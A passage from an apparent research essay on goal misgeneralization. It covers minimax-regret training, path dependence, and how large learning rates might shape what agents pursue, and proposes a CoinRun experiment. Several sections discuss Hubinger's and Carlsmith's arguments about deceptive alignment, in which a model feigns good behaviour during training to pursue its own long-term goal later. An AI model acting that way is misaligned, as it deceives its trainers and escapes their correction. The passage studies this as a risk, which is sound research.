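*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training objective that gives exceptions more weight. Standard training maximizes average reward, so an agent loses little by failing on rare levels. The other objective minimizes the worst expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable one. Levels on which the proxy fails then matter even if they are rare. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when an agent approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

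A theory that predicts goals from the learning rate would also need to describe goals mathematically. Quintin points out that this is difficult in a review of papers on the inductive biases of training methods. One common theory ranks functions by how easily a network learns them. It is easy to apply to smooth functions and to rapidly varying ones, but much harder to apply to deception or power-seeking. The results on sharpness have the same limitation, because no known rule connects the curvature of the loss to what an agent pursues.

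### Does the route through training matter?

Path dependence is the sensitivity of a trained model's behaviour to the details of its training run. If it is high, two runs that differ only in their random seed can generalize differently, and what a model learns first can influence what it learns later. If it is low, the data and the general biases of the training method determine the result. High path dependence makes checks and corrections early in training more useful, but it also means that a lab that copies another's training recipe with small changes may get a model with different goals.

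*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives evidence for both views. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data. Some copies performed alike on new tasks, while others generalized completely differently. So models that look interchangeable on one test can differ on another. In reinforcement learning, repeated runs of the same setup sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

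As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking, in which a network that has long failed to generalize eventually finds an exact solution to an arithmetic task. He also cites experiments that compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random until they fit the data. The two methods produced particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the path training takes matters little. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but said real training could fall in between or combine features of both.

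Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. He argues that this is a likely result for advanced systems under either view, for different reasons.

With high path dependence, the order of events matters. Early in training, the model has rough proxies for what its trainers want. Perfecting these proxies takes many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last, and the model will probably understand its own training process before they are perfect. Hubinger argues that turning one of the proxies into a long-term goal is then a quicker way to improve performance. A model with the long-term goal of getting gold coins has a reason to do whatever training rewards, so that it can get coins afterwards. Its performance no longer depends on what its ultimate goal is, so training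 does little to correct that goal.

With low path dependence, the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares the finished models. If training favours solutions that are simple to specify, it favours deceptive models, because many different long-term goals could motivate deception, while few match a complicated intended goal exactly. But deceptive models need extra reasoning to work out how to behave, so a preference for fast computation would make them less likely.

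In the comments on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk objects to both arguments. Making a goal long-term may not be a small change, because the model also has to be able to plan that far ahead. The deceptive model is also not clearly simpler, because it needs an accurate representation of the training objective to act on it, and an honest model could use the same representation as its goal.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses when the path training takes would not affect which kind of model it produces. Training might favour one kind strongly enough, and have enough directions to move in, that it always reaches that kind eventually. A deceptive model might appear first and then give way to a faster one that simply seeks reward, or the reverse might happen if simplicity counts for more than speed. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside to examine the arguments about the path, and notes that discussions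 of deceptive models often rest on the unstated assumption that early goals last.

Carlsmith also questions Hubinger's short cut. Gradient descent follows local slopes, so a partial change towards a long-term goal would itself have to improve performance. It isn't clear that a partial change would do so, though Carlsmith doesn't rule it out.

Larger steps don't obviously remove this difficulty. A large step can cross a barrier, as in the double well, but the slope at its starting point doesn't indicate what is on the other side. A large step could accidentally land on a deceptive solution or just as easily leave one.

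### What large learning rates add to the debate

The results on large steps suggest that the outcome of training is predictable at some learning rates and depends on the path taken at others. In the two-weight network, large steps can bring runs from quite different starting points to almost the same sharpness, so one could predict that sharpness fairly well from the learning rate without knowing exactly where a run started.

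Near the critical learning rate, an arbitrarily small change in the initial parameters can lead gradient descent to a very different minimum. Whether a large learning rate makes training more or less predictable therefore depends on how close it is to the critical value.

Both results are about parameters, and in these models every minimum computes the same function. They would matter for goals only if something similar happened among minima that behave differently. The network with one tanh unit is a small example for the systematic preference, because a large learning rate narrows the range of its possible outputs on new inputs. The theorems give no such example for near-critical sensitivity. The tiny perturbations that Kwok and colleagues made hardly changed average test accuracy, but the BERT result is a reason not to take that as proof that the networks behave the same elsewhere.

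The CIFAR-10 experiment by Barsbey and colleagues fits neither extreme. The first two passes through the data had a lasting effect, as high path dependence would suggest, but the effect was a systematic improvement rather than a random difference between runs. If goals behaved the same way, the learning rate early in training would affect them, and developers could learn how from earlier runs.

### A direct test

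A brief search found no experiment that compares the goals of agents trained at learning rates above and below the stability threshold, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

CoinRun would be a good setting for such an experiment. Agents that learn by trial and error generate their own data, so changing the learning rate would also change what they see. To keep the data the same, an experimenter could record a skilled player and train every agent to imitate the recordings. The coin would always be at the right-hand end of the level in one version and somewhere else in 2% of levels in another, to test whether large steps give those exceptions more influence on what the agent learns.

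The experimenter would give every agent the same architecture and train one agent from each combination of initial weights and batch order at every learning rate. One rate would be low enough to keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout training, another would bring the run to the edge of stability early, and a third would be just below the largest rate at which training converges. The experimenter would have to measure the sharpness during training, or the preconditioned sharpness for Adam, to confirm that each run was in the intended regime. A small network would be best, because training below the threshold can take many times more steps.

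All the runs would then finish with the same decay to the same low learning rate and stop at the same training loss. Otherwise, an agent might behave differently only because its weights were still oscillating or because it had learned less. Extra runs at a fixed learning rate with different batch sizes would help separate the effect of large steps from the effect of noise.

The experimenter would next put the coin in new places and count how often each agent went for the coin and how often it ran past to the end of the level. They would count agents that died or got stuck separately, since those are failures of ability. About 20 seeds per learning rate would usually be enough to distinguish a goal that half the agents learn from one that 90% learn, but not to detect smaller differences.

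If agents trained at the edge of stability went for the coin more or less often across most seeds, the learning rate would have a systematic effect on goals. If the average stayed the same but agents near the critical rate differed more from seed to seed, that would support path dependence. If neither the average nor the variation between seeds changed, the data and the architecture would probably matter more than the learning rate, at least in this game.

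A second experiment could use ordinary reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours per run, so 20 seeds at each of three learning rates would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, plus extra time for the slowest rate. The loss would keep changing, making it harder to tell which side of the threshold a run is on. If an effect appeared with recorded play but not in this experiment, that would suggest that how agents explore can outweigh the influence of the learning rate.
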